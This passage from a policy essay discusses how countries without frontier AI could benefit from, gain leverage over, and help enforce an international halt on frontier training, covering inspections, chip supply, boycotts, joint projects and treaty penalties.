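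One reply is that countries can benefit from AI without receiving the means to build it. Frontier states could pay for medicines, or for the electricity and internet connections that clinics need. Stauffacher argues that adapting existing open models to local languages, farming and health care gives countries most of the development benefit at a fraction of the cost. His proposal to fund open models as public goods would also fit a halt if the models stayed below the limit. His proposal for regional computing centres fits less well, because he recommends them partly because they would let poor countries jointly afford a frontier training run. Under a halt, such centres would need the same monitoring as any other large cluster.

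Monitoring deals with illegal training better than with misuse. Frontier states could reduce misuse by offering models only over the internet, where a company can block dangerous requests, but the company or its government could then cut off a whole country. No one can withdraw an open model once it is released, so a hospital can keep using it, but so can a terrorist. A reasonable compromise would be to release models openly only if testers find little danger in them, and to provide stronger ones over the internet under a contract that no single government could cancel.

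Remote access also exposes countries to attacks on data centres abroad. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Countries therefore have a security reason to want some computing power at home, even if remote access costs less.

Refusing to share could also spread the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that controls on chips encourage smuggling, training methods that need less compute, and independent supply chains. A country with guaranteed access to useful AI has less reason to pursue them. This is a good reason to offer access on terms that inspectors can check, but not to hand out chips freely.

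Frontier states might also threaten to cut off access to AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. During a halt, Washington or Beijing could tell a government to support lifting the halt or lose its AI services. An agreement should therefore make access depend on whether a country keeps to the limits, never on how it votes. Paying several years of benefits into a jointly run fund in advance would weaken the threat further.

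### Where leverage comes from

Good arguments may not persuade a frontier state that can get what it wants while ignoring them. States without frontier AI therefore also need leverage, and they have several sources of it.

Any state can refuse to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settled the details of its inspections with the IAEA. A halt could work the same way, and a government could ask for reports on inspections in the United States and China before it opened its own data centres. This leverage is greatest for countries with many chips, and a country like Malawi has little to inspect. Refusing inspectors can also be dangerous under a treaty that permits strikes on suspected violators, because the government may look as if it is hiding something.

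Supplier states can refuse to sell chips, memory or machines, and countries with minerals or ports also have some influence. The United States has been recruiting such partners through Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI and semiconductors, while China recruits for its own AI organisation. By the end of June, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, Chile and Panama. After the US government restricted Fable 5, many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. They could use the same negotiations to ask for a say in lifting a halt.

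States without frontier AI also have some power as customers. American language models received about 93% of visits to the main platforms' websites in August 2025, according to an analysis cited by Lean, so their makers have foreign sales to lose. During a halt, these companies could not release much more capable models and would depend longer on sales of their existing ones. A large group of countries could threaten to stop buying from any company that resumed training without approval. But a boycott would hurt hospitals and businesses that relied on those models, and few governments could sustain one alone.

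#### Joint AI projects

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or be weaker without them. None could easily pay alone for a programme whose largest training run may cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, but they could pool computing centres, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, although that count includes people who have already moved to American companies and may not want to return.

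Abecassis and colleagues expect the resulting models to give these countries more influence in negotiations over AI. They probably would, since a halt would then need a third builder's consent. But the strategy increases the danger a halt is meant to prevent. The European Union plans five computing centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, and if those chips matched the H100, the centres could together reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than an hour and a half. The strategy would also give the new power to the richer middle countries, while poor countries would still have to rely on someone else's vote.

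A joint project could instead train only models below the limit and build the capacity to test models and verify compliance. Its members would have less power to threaten anyone, but they could check American and Chinese claims themselves. The project would also weaken the argument that only the frontier states know enough to decide.

#### Refusing to enforce

Governments could also threaten to sign a halt and then do little to enforce it. Customs officers could let chips through, or officials could ignore an unregistered cluster. This would take almost no effort, and frontier states would find it hard to prove. But a government that believes AI could kill its people would endanger them by carrying out the threat, so frontier states may doubt that it would. The threat is more credible from a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, so it is least useful to the states that most want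 a strict halt.

They could avoid this problem by writing the penalty into the agreement. If the United States and China resumed development without the approval the agreement required, suppliers would have to stop selling them chips and machines, and inspectors would stop policing third countries on their behalf. This threat is easier to believe because governments would have to act only after the halt had failed. The penalty would do little against a single training run on chips the two countries already had, but it would make a long return to frontier development slower and more expensive.
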